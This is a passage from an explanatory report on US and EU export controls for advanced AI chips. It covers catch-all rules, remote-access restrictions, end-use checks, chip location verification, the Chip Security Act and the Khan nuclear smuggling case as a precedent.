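Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq equipped its secret nuclear weapons programme largely with dual-use goods from Western companies, including machine tools, vacuum equipment and power supplies. State enterprises and front companies placed the orders and said the goods were for civilian use. Many of the goods were not on any control list or fell below the listed specifications, so a supplier could legally sell them even if it had doubts about the customer.

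The United States announced its Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990, before inspectors had uncovered the full programme. The regulations that followed in 1991 extended catch-all controls to chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The four regimes took more than a decade to add similar provisions.

| Adopted by | Year | Uses covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1990–91 | Chemical and biological weapons, missiles (a nuclear control already existed) |
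| European Union | 1994 | Weapons of mass destruction; certain military uses added in 2000 |
| Australia Group | 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons |
| MTCR | 2003 | Missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 2003 | Military uses in embargoed destinations |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2004 | Nuclear explosives and unsafeguarded nuclear work |

Wassenaar's provision would do little to support a chip control aimed at China. It covers destinations under a UN Security Council arms embargo, or under a regional embargo that the exporting state observes, and the UN has no arms embargo on China.

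### What the exporter has to know

An American catch-all control can apply when the exporter knows of a forbidden use, has reason to know of it, or has been told by the government that it needs a licence. The EAR's definition of "knowledge" covers the first two and includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. An exporter that deliberately ignores evidence or avoids asking questions is also treated as having knowledge.

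Suppose a trading company in Shanghai orders 5,000 chips with the specifications of Nvidia's H20 in early 2025. No list entry for AI chips covers them. But since October 2022, American exporters have needed a licence for many unlisted chips and computers if they know the goods will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a small sports hall. An H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,550 of them reach the 32-bit threshold, and the order is large enough to build a supercomputer.

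| What the seller learns | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| The buyer's name, address and order | Check the parties against the lists of restricted buyers |
| The delivery address belongs to a freight company, and the buyer won't name the users | Treat this as a warning sign and ask more before shipping |
| The buyer produces credible contracts with twenty separate companies | Keep the records; it may ship |
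| An engineer mentions that all the chips will go into one machine | Apply for a licence |
| BIS writes that these chips present an unacceptable risk | Apply for a licence, even if the buyer's explanation was convincing |

The seller's duty to investigate a warning sign therefore arises before any duty to get a licence. The seller may resolve the warning sign, apply for a licence or give up the sale, but it may not ship while the question is open. In practice, much depends on the salespeople who first see the order, who have little reason to look for problems with a large one.

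### Letters to chipmakers

A letter from BIS removes this dependence on the seller's judgment. On 26 August 2022, BIS told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. The requirement also covered future chips with roughly the A100's performance and interconnect speed. AMD received similar instructions about its MI250. Six weeks later, BIS published a list entry that applied to every company.

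The H20 letter of April 2025 cited the risk that the chip would be used in a supercomputer, which is consistent with the calculation above. Nvidia, which had already made or ordered large quantities of the chip, announced that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion.

BIS can write such a letter in days, whereas a new list entry takes months. However, the letter binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may not know what the new limit is. These letters also used a catch-all power in an unusual way, because they named no suspicious customer and described the chips by performance. Each therefore worked like an unpublished list entry for one company. A regime could not easily adopt this method, because its members would learn about the limit only if the issuing government or the company told them.

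### Supercomputers and AI training as end uses

The supercomputer rule defines a forbidden use by the size of the machine, so officials don't have to show what it will calculate. BIS extended the rule to more countries in October 2023 (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). But the definition suits older scientific computing better than AI, because it counts only 64-bit and 32-bit operations. A designer can also avoid the rule by spreading the machine over a larger building so that it exceeds the volume limit, though this makes the connections between chips longer.

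BIS addressed AI training in guidance of 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It advised that exporters might need a licence if they knew that someone would use advanced chips to train a model for a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This included chips sold to foreign cloud providers. American citizens and companies might also need a licence to support such training in other ways.

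An exporter would have to know about the training and later use of a model that did not yet exist. A weapons laboratory's purpose might be clear, but a general language model could summarise both contracts and intelligence reports. BIS also gave exporters warning signs to look for and, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), directed particular scrutiny to data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power to run roughly 7,000 H100s.

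### Named companies and their affiliates

The Entity List requires exporters to know less because BIS has already identified the buyer. Allen and Goldston define its members as people, companies, facilities and government institutions that take part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. For most listed parties, an exporter needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, even ordinary computers that it could otherwise sell freely, and BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

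BIS created the list in 1997, and by September 2025 it had about 3,400 entries, about 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. The Chinese entries include Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. But a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, and for most of the list's history exporters could sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company unless they knew the goods would reach the parent. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023, for example, but did not add several of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

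The affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 was supposed to close this gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that direct and indirect shares count, and that exporters must add up the shares of several listed owners. A joint venture owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would fall under the rule, while a company owned 49 per cent by Huawei would not.

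The rule could affect tens of thousands of companies, according to *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025). BIS feared that listed companies were creating new foreign firms to evade the restrictions. One of the best-known examples cited by the rule's supporters is Honor, a smartphone brand that Huawei sold in 2020 to a consortium that included the Chinese government. BIS never listed Honor, and a 50 per cent ownership test would not catch a complete sale like this unless the new owners were themselves listed. A trade lawyer told Reuters that "the game of whack-a-mole will continue" as companies restructure again.

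The rule was in force for only six weeks before the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports. The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. The two governments had already extended the truce to the same date, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). BIS has not announced whether the rule will return unchanged.

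Lawyers disagree about what exporters should do during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that exporters still have an affirmative duty under "Red Flag 29", the warning sign that concerns listed owners. K&L Gates reads the suspension as covering the entire rule, and BIS's text suspends the rule's changes to the part of the EAR that contains the red flags. Crowell & Moring's advice may be prudent, but its legal basis is not obvious. Under either reading, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent.

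The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for chipmaking tools and less powerful chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply 3A090 chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, whether or not BIS has listed the company (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy H100s could still rent them through cloud companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as a top cloud customer of Oracle, Google and several others.

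Most of the industry thought this was legal. The 2023 requirement covered chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and many companies read this as the buyer or owner of the chips. In November 2026 BIS gave the words a wider meaning. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says they have always included a Chinese company that remotely uses more than 50 per cent of a data centre's computing power, and advises companies in violation to disclose the violation voluntarily.

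Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The claims are also in tension with BIS's own record. As recently as 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told bona fide data-centre operators that its guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers did not require them to stop using installed chips "until further notice". An operator could reasonably have read this as permission to keep using them.

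### How Section 744.24 works

Besides relying on the wider reading, BIS created Section 744.24 of the EAR in its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The section requires a licence to send AI chips, servers or related software and technology to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the total for all the chips in question). Covered companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China.

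For the H100, the limit is about 758 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824), or 95 servers of eight chips each. Newer hardware reaches the limit in much smaller quantities. National Law Review calculates that four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system are enough.

Suppose the operator of the imagined 100 servers, each with eight H100s, installs them in Poland, where the destination alone requires no licence. If it plans to rent all of them to ByteDance, the total is 12.7 million and the seller needs a licence. If it rents out 94 of them, the total is 11.9 million and Section 744.24 does not apply. But ByteDance would then be using 94 per cent of the data centre, so the seller would need a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement. The two tests catch different arrangements:

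| H100s in the Polish data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 50 per cent of the data centre | Over 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | No | No |

Splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites would not necessarily help. BIS counts data centres as one if they share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, even if the link between them is only digital. It is less clear whether BIS also combines the access of several Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests it does. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the computing power of each customer group.

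The chip seller has to find out whom the data centre serves. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, which must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the restricted countries. The ownership check is partly meant to catch companies that reorganise or spin off a subsidiary. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is stricter than the older catch-all controls, under which an evasive answer was a reason to ask more questions.

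The checks must also go beyond the data centre's direct customers. Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in Poland and trains a model for a Chinese carmaker. According to Holland & Knight, this counts as access for a Chinese company, and providing a model to one can also count. Read literally, the provision of models could include a start-up that trains a model for the world market and sells it to one Chinese client.

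The requirement continues after delivery. If the Polish operator gains its first large Chinese customer two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Poland that needs BIS's permission, even if the operator had no part in the original import. Exporters that ship without a licence must therefore warn recipients about the restriction, according to National Law Review.

No licence exceptions are available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. Section 744.24 contains no exemption for data centres owned by American companies, unlike the separate requirement for five countries. It excludes computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media do. The exporter has to report such arrangements to BIS. A system that also generates text, images, video or software does not qualify for the exclusion.

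Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to continue doing so. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman think it may include anything above 12 million TPP. Katten point out that, in the explanatory part of the rule, BIS wrote that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, although the regulation itself excludes them.

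The section does not cover data centres in the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. It therefore does not prohibit a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia.

The effect of the 12 million TPP limit on a Chinese developer depends on the model being trained. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. With 758 such chips, just under the limit, the same work would take about five months. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that several governments have used, would take more than ten years if the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. A customer just below the limit could therefore train a strong model of late 2024 but would struggle to train one at the frontier. The limit also applies to capacity at a given time, not total use. Renting 700 H100s for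 a year provides far more computing than renting 1,000 for a week, but only the week's rental exceeds the limit.

### Whether BIS can regulate computing services

BIS had long told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate it. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it has not become law. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie said in August 2026 that it was "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department could not regulate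 remote access.

BIS has a good case for its authority when a company is exporting chips. The 2018 export control act lets it restrict exports of controlled items to particular end uses, and Section 744.24 applies the licence requirement to the hardware. Blocking a server export because of the customers it will serve is similar to blocking a pump export because of what the pump will be used to make.

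The argument is weaker when the chips are already in place. If a Polish operator signs up a Chinese customer, no chip moves or changes hands. BIS can point out that the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. Critics can answer that the operator is still the end user and is selling a service, as BIS used to advise. The 90-day deadline has the least clear basis, since WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

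The government was apparently divided. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A court may not settle the question soon, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual ways of challenging a regulation. A data centre might have to wait until BIS tries to penalise it before it can challenge the rule.

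### Catch-all controls in the EU

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 has catch-all controls for a narrower set of uses:

- weapons of mass destruction and missiles that can deliver them
- certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported without permission
- cyber-surveillance equipment that might serve internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law

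An exporter needs permission if its national authority tells it that the goods may be for such a use. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the duty to exporters that have grounds to suspect such a use.

If a German company sells a Chinese internet firm servers whose chips fall just outside the EU's control list, none of the EU's catch-all controls applies, even if the company knows the firm will train a large language model. One would apply if the firm were designing nuclear missiles. A sale to the Chinese army would be harder to classify. The military control mainly covers goods built into weapons and equipment used to produce them, and servers running a model that plans the army's deliveries are neither. The EU's arms embargo on China also rests on a 1989 political declaration, so there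 is some doubt about whether it triggers the control.

The regulation has no control designed for rented computing power. The US rule still applies to a European data centre that uses American chips, so the operator may need the US government's permission to serve a customer that no European authority objects to.

The regimes developed catch-all controls mainly for weapons of mass destruction, and the United States has stretched this justification. In October 2022, BIS restricted American citizens' support for advanced chip production in China on the grounds that such work "could involve 'support'" for uses related to weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston call this judgment novel. An EU authority that applied the same reasoning to AI training would probably have to show a much closer link to a weapon.

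### Can officials define and observe AI training?

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium, so governments can define it by a measurable change in a material. Enrichment also needs specialised equipment and leaves physical traces. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface in a plant and find particles that show how far the operator has enriched the uranium.

Governments can define AI training too, as the use of data to adjust a model's weights, and can limit the definition to large models by counting computing operations. But training is becoming harder to distinguish from running a model. In reinforcement learning, chips may spend most of their time generating answers, which the developer then scores and uses to adjust the weights. A developer can also train a model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science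 adviser, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had used distillation from American models to train its Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. A developer can generate the outputs in one data centre and train on them in another, and neither operator has to see the whole process.

A data-centre operator knows how many chips each customer has reserved, for how long, and how much electricity the chips use. Large training runs often keep thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks. These signs can justify asking the customer about the work, but a company serving millions of users also keeps many chips busy, and the same chips can switch between training and serving users within minutes. To confirm which the customer is doing, the operator would have to examine the customer's software and data, which cloud contracts usually protect.

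Section 744.24 mostly avoids this problem by making the licence depend on who the customer is and how much computing power it can use. Operators can check both from contracts, ownership records and technical logs, though a determined buyer can hide its ownership. This test is probably more workable for controlling AI than one based on a model's purpose. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese military contractor face the same licence requirement if they rent the same number of chips, so the test suits strategic denial better than nonproliferation.

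To apply the recommender exclusion, BIS still needs to know what the chips are being used for. A social media company could rent 5,000 chips to rank videos and use some of them at night to train a language model, and the exporter's report to BIS would not reveal it. The H200 policy of January 2026 has a similar weakness. According to the law firm Fenwick, one of the policy's conditions is that the recipient and its cloud customers will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users they have not disclosed to BIS. An inspector who measures a plant's uranium may notice that some is missing, but a customer can copy model weights without removing anything from the data centre.

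## Checking where chips are after delivery

Suppose BIS licenses the Malaysian operator's 100 servers and they arrive in December 2026. The licence limits who may use them and where. To check compliance, American officials can visit the data centre, collect records from the companies involved, or estimate the chips' location from their replies to messages over the internet.

### An end-use check

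Officials may visit a buyer before deciding on a licence, to see whether it is what it claims to be, or after delivery, to see whether it still has the goods. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these visits end-use checks. Officials use licence files, export declarations and tips to choose which buyers to visit. A new company that orders far more servers than its building could power would be an obvious choice.

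American officials have no right to enter a building in Malaysia, so they need the operator's cooperation and at least the tolerance of the Malaysian government. Under a procedure the United States and China agreed on in 2004, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges American officials' visits in China and sends its own officials along. Arranging visits through the ministry also gives the buyer time to prepare.

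The visitor may be an export control officer from a nearby embassy or an agent from the United States. In Malaysia, the officer would ask the manager about who uses the servers and for what, then walk through the server hall and compare model and serial numbers with the invoice and the licence. Officers usually count servers without opening each one to count the chips inside. If the operator can produce only 80 of the 100, the officer asks for sale or repair records for the other 20.

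If officials cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, BIS can put it on the Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that buyer, and they must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that require no licence. Since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts to move the company to the Entity List. In December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List under this policy. It also took some two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List because the ministry in Beijing had let the checks go ahead.

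### How many chips officials could inspect

BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks on goods of every kind in fiscal year 2023. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and the one in Singapore covered most of South-East Asia.

BIS publishes no yearly count of AI chip exports, so any estimate of the share it could inspect needs assumptions. Suppose 3 million AI chips a year go to foreign data centres, a tenth of the 1,500 checks concern them, and each visit covers 100 servers with eight chips each. Officials would then inspect 150 × 800 = 120,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the total. If all 150 visits went to the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for companies with Chinese ties by May 2026, they could cover about 14 per cent of those chips. Using all 1,500 checks for AI chips would raise the share of total exports inspected to 40 per cent, but would leave no checks for other goods,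 such as machine tools and aircraft parts.

Officials can detect a large diversion by checking a random sample of servers. If a tenth of a data centre's servers are missing and an officer picks 30 serial numbers at random from the exporter's records, the chance that at least one of the 30 is missing is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96 per cent. The officer has to choose the numbers, and should see the servers running because a smuggler can put copied labels on empty cases.

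Sampling works much less well against small buyers. If a smuggler has split 1,000 servers among 100 companies, officials have to visit many addresses to learn what one visit to a large data centre would have shown. A successful check also confirms where the servers are only on the day of the visit, and the operator could sell them a week later.

### Why nuclear material is easier to follow

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because nearly every buyer's government has already agreed to their visits under the NPT. These governments declare their nuclear material and report changes, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. Between visits, the agency's seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

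The accounting works like a bank balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium, receives 100 and ships 80 should have 420 at the end. If inspectors measure 419, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and they have to judge whether measurement error could explain it.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted one by one and each can carry its own serial number, so measurement error can't explain a missing chip. A data centre that starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends 300 away for repair should have 11,700 on site. Repairs are a weak point because an operator can report a working chip as broken and sell it. Inspectors would have to follow the chip to the repairer or see proof that it was destroyed.

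| Condition | Nuclear material | AI chips in large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's country accepts inspection | Yes, by treaty | Only through licences or bilateral deals |
| Inspectors can account for quantities | Yes, within measurement error | Yes, exactly, if sellers record serial numbers |
| Few places to inspect | About 1,300 facilities and other locations | Few very large sites, but many small ones |
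| Monitoring between visits | Seals and cameras | No common system |

Large data centres are hard to hide. BIS's 2025 guidance implies that 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on electricity use would raise a false alarm.

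A server with eight H100s needs only about 10 kilowatts and fits in an ordinary equipment room. Smugglers don't need a large data centre until they want to train a large model, and by then the servers may be in China, where American officials cannot inspect them freely.

Governments could start tracking AI chips at the factory. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants made chips at generations below 14 nanometres in 2023. Each plant could enter every AI chip it makes in a register, and later owners could record sales, repairs and scrapping. The register would give inspectors the initial count of chips they now lack, but it would not prove that a recorded owner still has a chip.

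### Measuring location from reply times

A chip can help to show where it is by answering messages from a server at a known place, called a landmark. The chip needs a secret key, which the manufacturer stores in it. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark uses the signature to confirm which chip has answered.
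4. It calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in the time.

Greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so each millisecond of reply time corresponds to a distance of at most 150 kilometres.

Suppose the operator's data centre is in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, about 310 kilometres away. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly two-thirds of its full speed, so a reply takes at least 3 milliseconds, and indirect cables and processing might raise this to 8. Even at the full speed of light, a signal can travel at most 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so an 8-millisecond reply means the chip is at most 8 × 150 = 1,200 kilometres from Singapore. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there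 would take at least 17 milliseconds.

The chip could still be in Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City, which are both within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore. If a second landmark in Penang, in north-western Malaysia, gets a reply from the chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of Penang, which rules out both cities. Southern Thailand, Singapore and part of Sumatra remain possible.

An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Using the speed of light in fibre for the calculation would tighten the limit on the chip's distance from the landmark from 1,200 kilometres to 800. But radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so a smuggler with a direct radio link could then make a chip seem closer than it is.

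Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would be enough to check where chips are, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. That is small compared with the price of even one large order of chips. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign its replies to the servers.

### What a reply leaves open

A reply shows that a device holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at a certain moment, but not who was using the chip or for what. If the operator in Kuala Lumpur rented all its servers to ByteDance, every chip would pass the test, so the checks on remote-access customers would still be necessary.

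A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, behind a firewall or broken. If 1 per cent of 3 million chips didn't respond in a given week, officials would have 30,000 to account for. Most would probably belong to a much smaller number of sites. Officials would still need to inspect sites in person, but the missing responses would help them decide which to visit and so make inspections more productive.

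The method also depends on keeping the key secret. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a small device with the key in Malaysia and send the chip to China. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A well-equipped state laboratory could probably open individual chips, but Ansari considers opening thousands economically implausible. A software flaw shared by every chip of one model, or a backdoor added during manufacture, would be much more dangerous.

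Customers also object that the replies could reveal how many chips a company has and when it adds more, and banks or armed forces may refuse to connect their machines to an outside server. A neutral organisation could run the landmarks and report only the chips that fail the test, though customers would have to trust that organisation.

The dispute over trust has already affected sales to China. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off-switches and argued that adding them would help hackers. A location check doesn't require an off-switch, but a foreign customer may doubt that the US government would stop at checking location. Some proposals would disable a chip if its location can't be verified.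 Ansari points out that the IAEA cannot switch off a reactor, and expects importing countries to resist giving a few chip-producing states the power to switch off chips.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service for data-centre operators. Reuters reported at the time that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and that it would first be available for the Blackwell generation. An honest operator can use the service to help prove where its chips are, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

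### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates each method by the most advanced version that researchers or companies have documented. The ratings come from a review of published work, and Ansari did not test the devices. Those most relevant to export control are:

| Method | Readiness | What officials could learn or do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Ready | See whether servers are on site that day |
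| Power monitoring | Ready for rough estimates | See whether a large cluster is running |
| Analysis of trade data | Ready | Find unusual routes and intermediaries |
| Chip register | Near-term | Look up who should have each chip |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Set a maximum distance from a landmark |
| Tamper-resistant location hardware | Needs research | Rely on the result even if the owner attacks the chip |
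| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Measure how much computing it has done |
| Remote disabling | Needs research; political feasibility speculative | Stop a diverted chip from working |

"Ready" here means that an inspection needs no new technology, though governments may still lack enough inspectors or permission to enter. Ansari also cites a study that found that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, are not yet feasible.

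The methods that would reveal most about a chip's use are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that reliable on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If companies started in January 2027, it would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may make more of its own chips, which foreign governments could not control in this way.

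Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, since no chip can resist every attack. The IAEA's seals work similarly, because a plant operator can easily break one but cannot easily replace it without leaving evidence. For chips, the approach works only if inspectors can later examine the hardware, which again raises the problem of consent.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors after delivery and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

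The Chip Security Act would let the commerce secretary choose how exported chips are tracked. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the tracking could consist of inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, using techniques that are feasible at the time. "Periodic on-site audits" would qualify.

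Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the act does not require periodic audits to be unannounced, so an operator could borrow servers for the day or hide evidence. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the secretary could still demand surprise visits. The choice of mechanism matters more, because the act would add little to the assurances exporters already collect if the secretary accepted written statements from buyers.

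In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is consistent with the service Nvidia announced in 2025, but it is easier to make a feature work for willing customers than against smugglers.

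The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill by November 2026. Eastland's anonymous sources said that congressional leaders cleared it and the MATCH Act for the final package on 3 December, and that the text had changed little. It was not yet law. If it passes in December with the deadline in the March version, the requirement may not apply until December 2027. The March version covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer, so it apparently would not cover chips that stay where they are already installed.

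### Reports from sellers and host countries

BIS already receives some records through the monthly reports on licence-free sales to American-owned companies in Malaysia and the other four countries named in November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the contents:

- every party to the transaction, its role and its parent companies' headquarters
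- the final destination and any end users other than the final recipient
- each product's classification, name, stock code, TPP and quantity
- the date of each export, re-export or transfer within a country

If an American cloud company puts 100 servers in a Malaysian data centre, BIS will learn that they went there and who received them. The report covers only the shipment, so BIS will hear nothing more if the servers stay in place, or if they are stolen and nobody reports it. The AI Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly reports would have covered installed chips too. Greenberg Traurig's list doesn't mention serial numbers, which an officer would need to match a particular server to a particular shipment.

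Morrison Foerster notes that the reporting duty also applies to companies that re-export the chips or transfer them within a country, so it can pass from the original seller to a later one. Honest companies will therefore file reports as the chips move. A smuggler will not report a sale to China, but BIS can compare the reports with what its officers find.

Malaysia may soon collect information that BIS cannot easily get. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA, a small outlet whose account needs confirmation from the ministry. Officials could check the two figures against each other. A data centre that has imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 megawatts when all the chips are running at full load. If it never draws more than 7 megawatts, officials have reason to ask whether half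 the chips are somewhere else.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to give 30 days' notice before they export or tranship American AI chips. Its officials could use declared imports and exports to calculate how many chips should still be in the country, much as the IAEA does for uranium. They could then send their own inspectors to count the chips without another government's consent.

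## Detecting and stopping smuggling

Investigators could learn from Malaysia's import and export figures that chips are missing, but they would still have to find out who took them and where they went. Governments have done this kind of work in the nuclear trade since the 1970s, and their best-known case also involved Malaysia.

### The Khan network and the BBC China

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped develop gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took designs and suppliers' names home to Pakistan. European suppliers then sold Pakistani agents much of what the country's enrichment programme needed. From about 1987 Khan and his suppliers also sold centrifuge technology abroad, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya.

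A Malaysian police report of February 2004 describes part of the Libyan order. Khan's associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, placed a contract worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million) with a Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering. The company sent four consignments of parts to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. It said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The police accepted this, because the parts were semi-finished and an ordinary machinist would not have recognised them.

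Informants gave the shipment away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in 2004 that American spies had penetrated the network over several years. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supervised the work in Malaysia, later said that he had tipped off the CIA about the delivery. In October 2003, at the German government's request, the German owner of the cargo ship BBC China diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts but missed another, which reached Libya the following March.

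By then the network had been selling abroad for about sixteen years. Intelligence services that penetrate such a network must choose between seizing goods early, which may expose their informants, and waiting, which lets more goods through. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. How much the seizure contributed to that decision is disputed, because Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States that March. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and was pardoned the next day. A German court later sentenced one of his suppliers, Gotthard Lerch, to five and a half years in prison.

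### Pressure transducers for Iran

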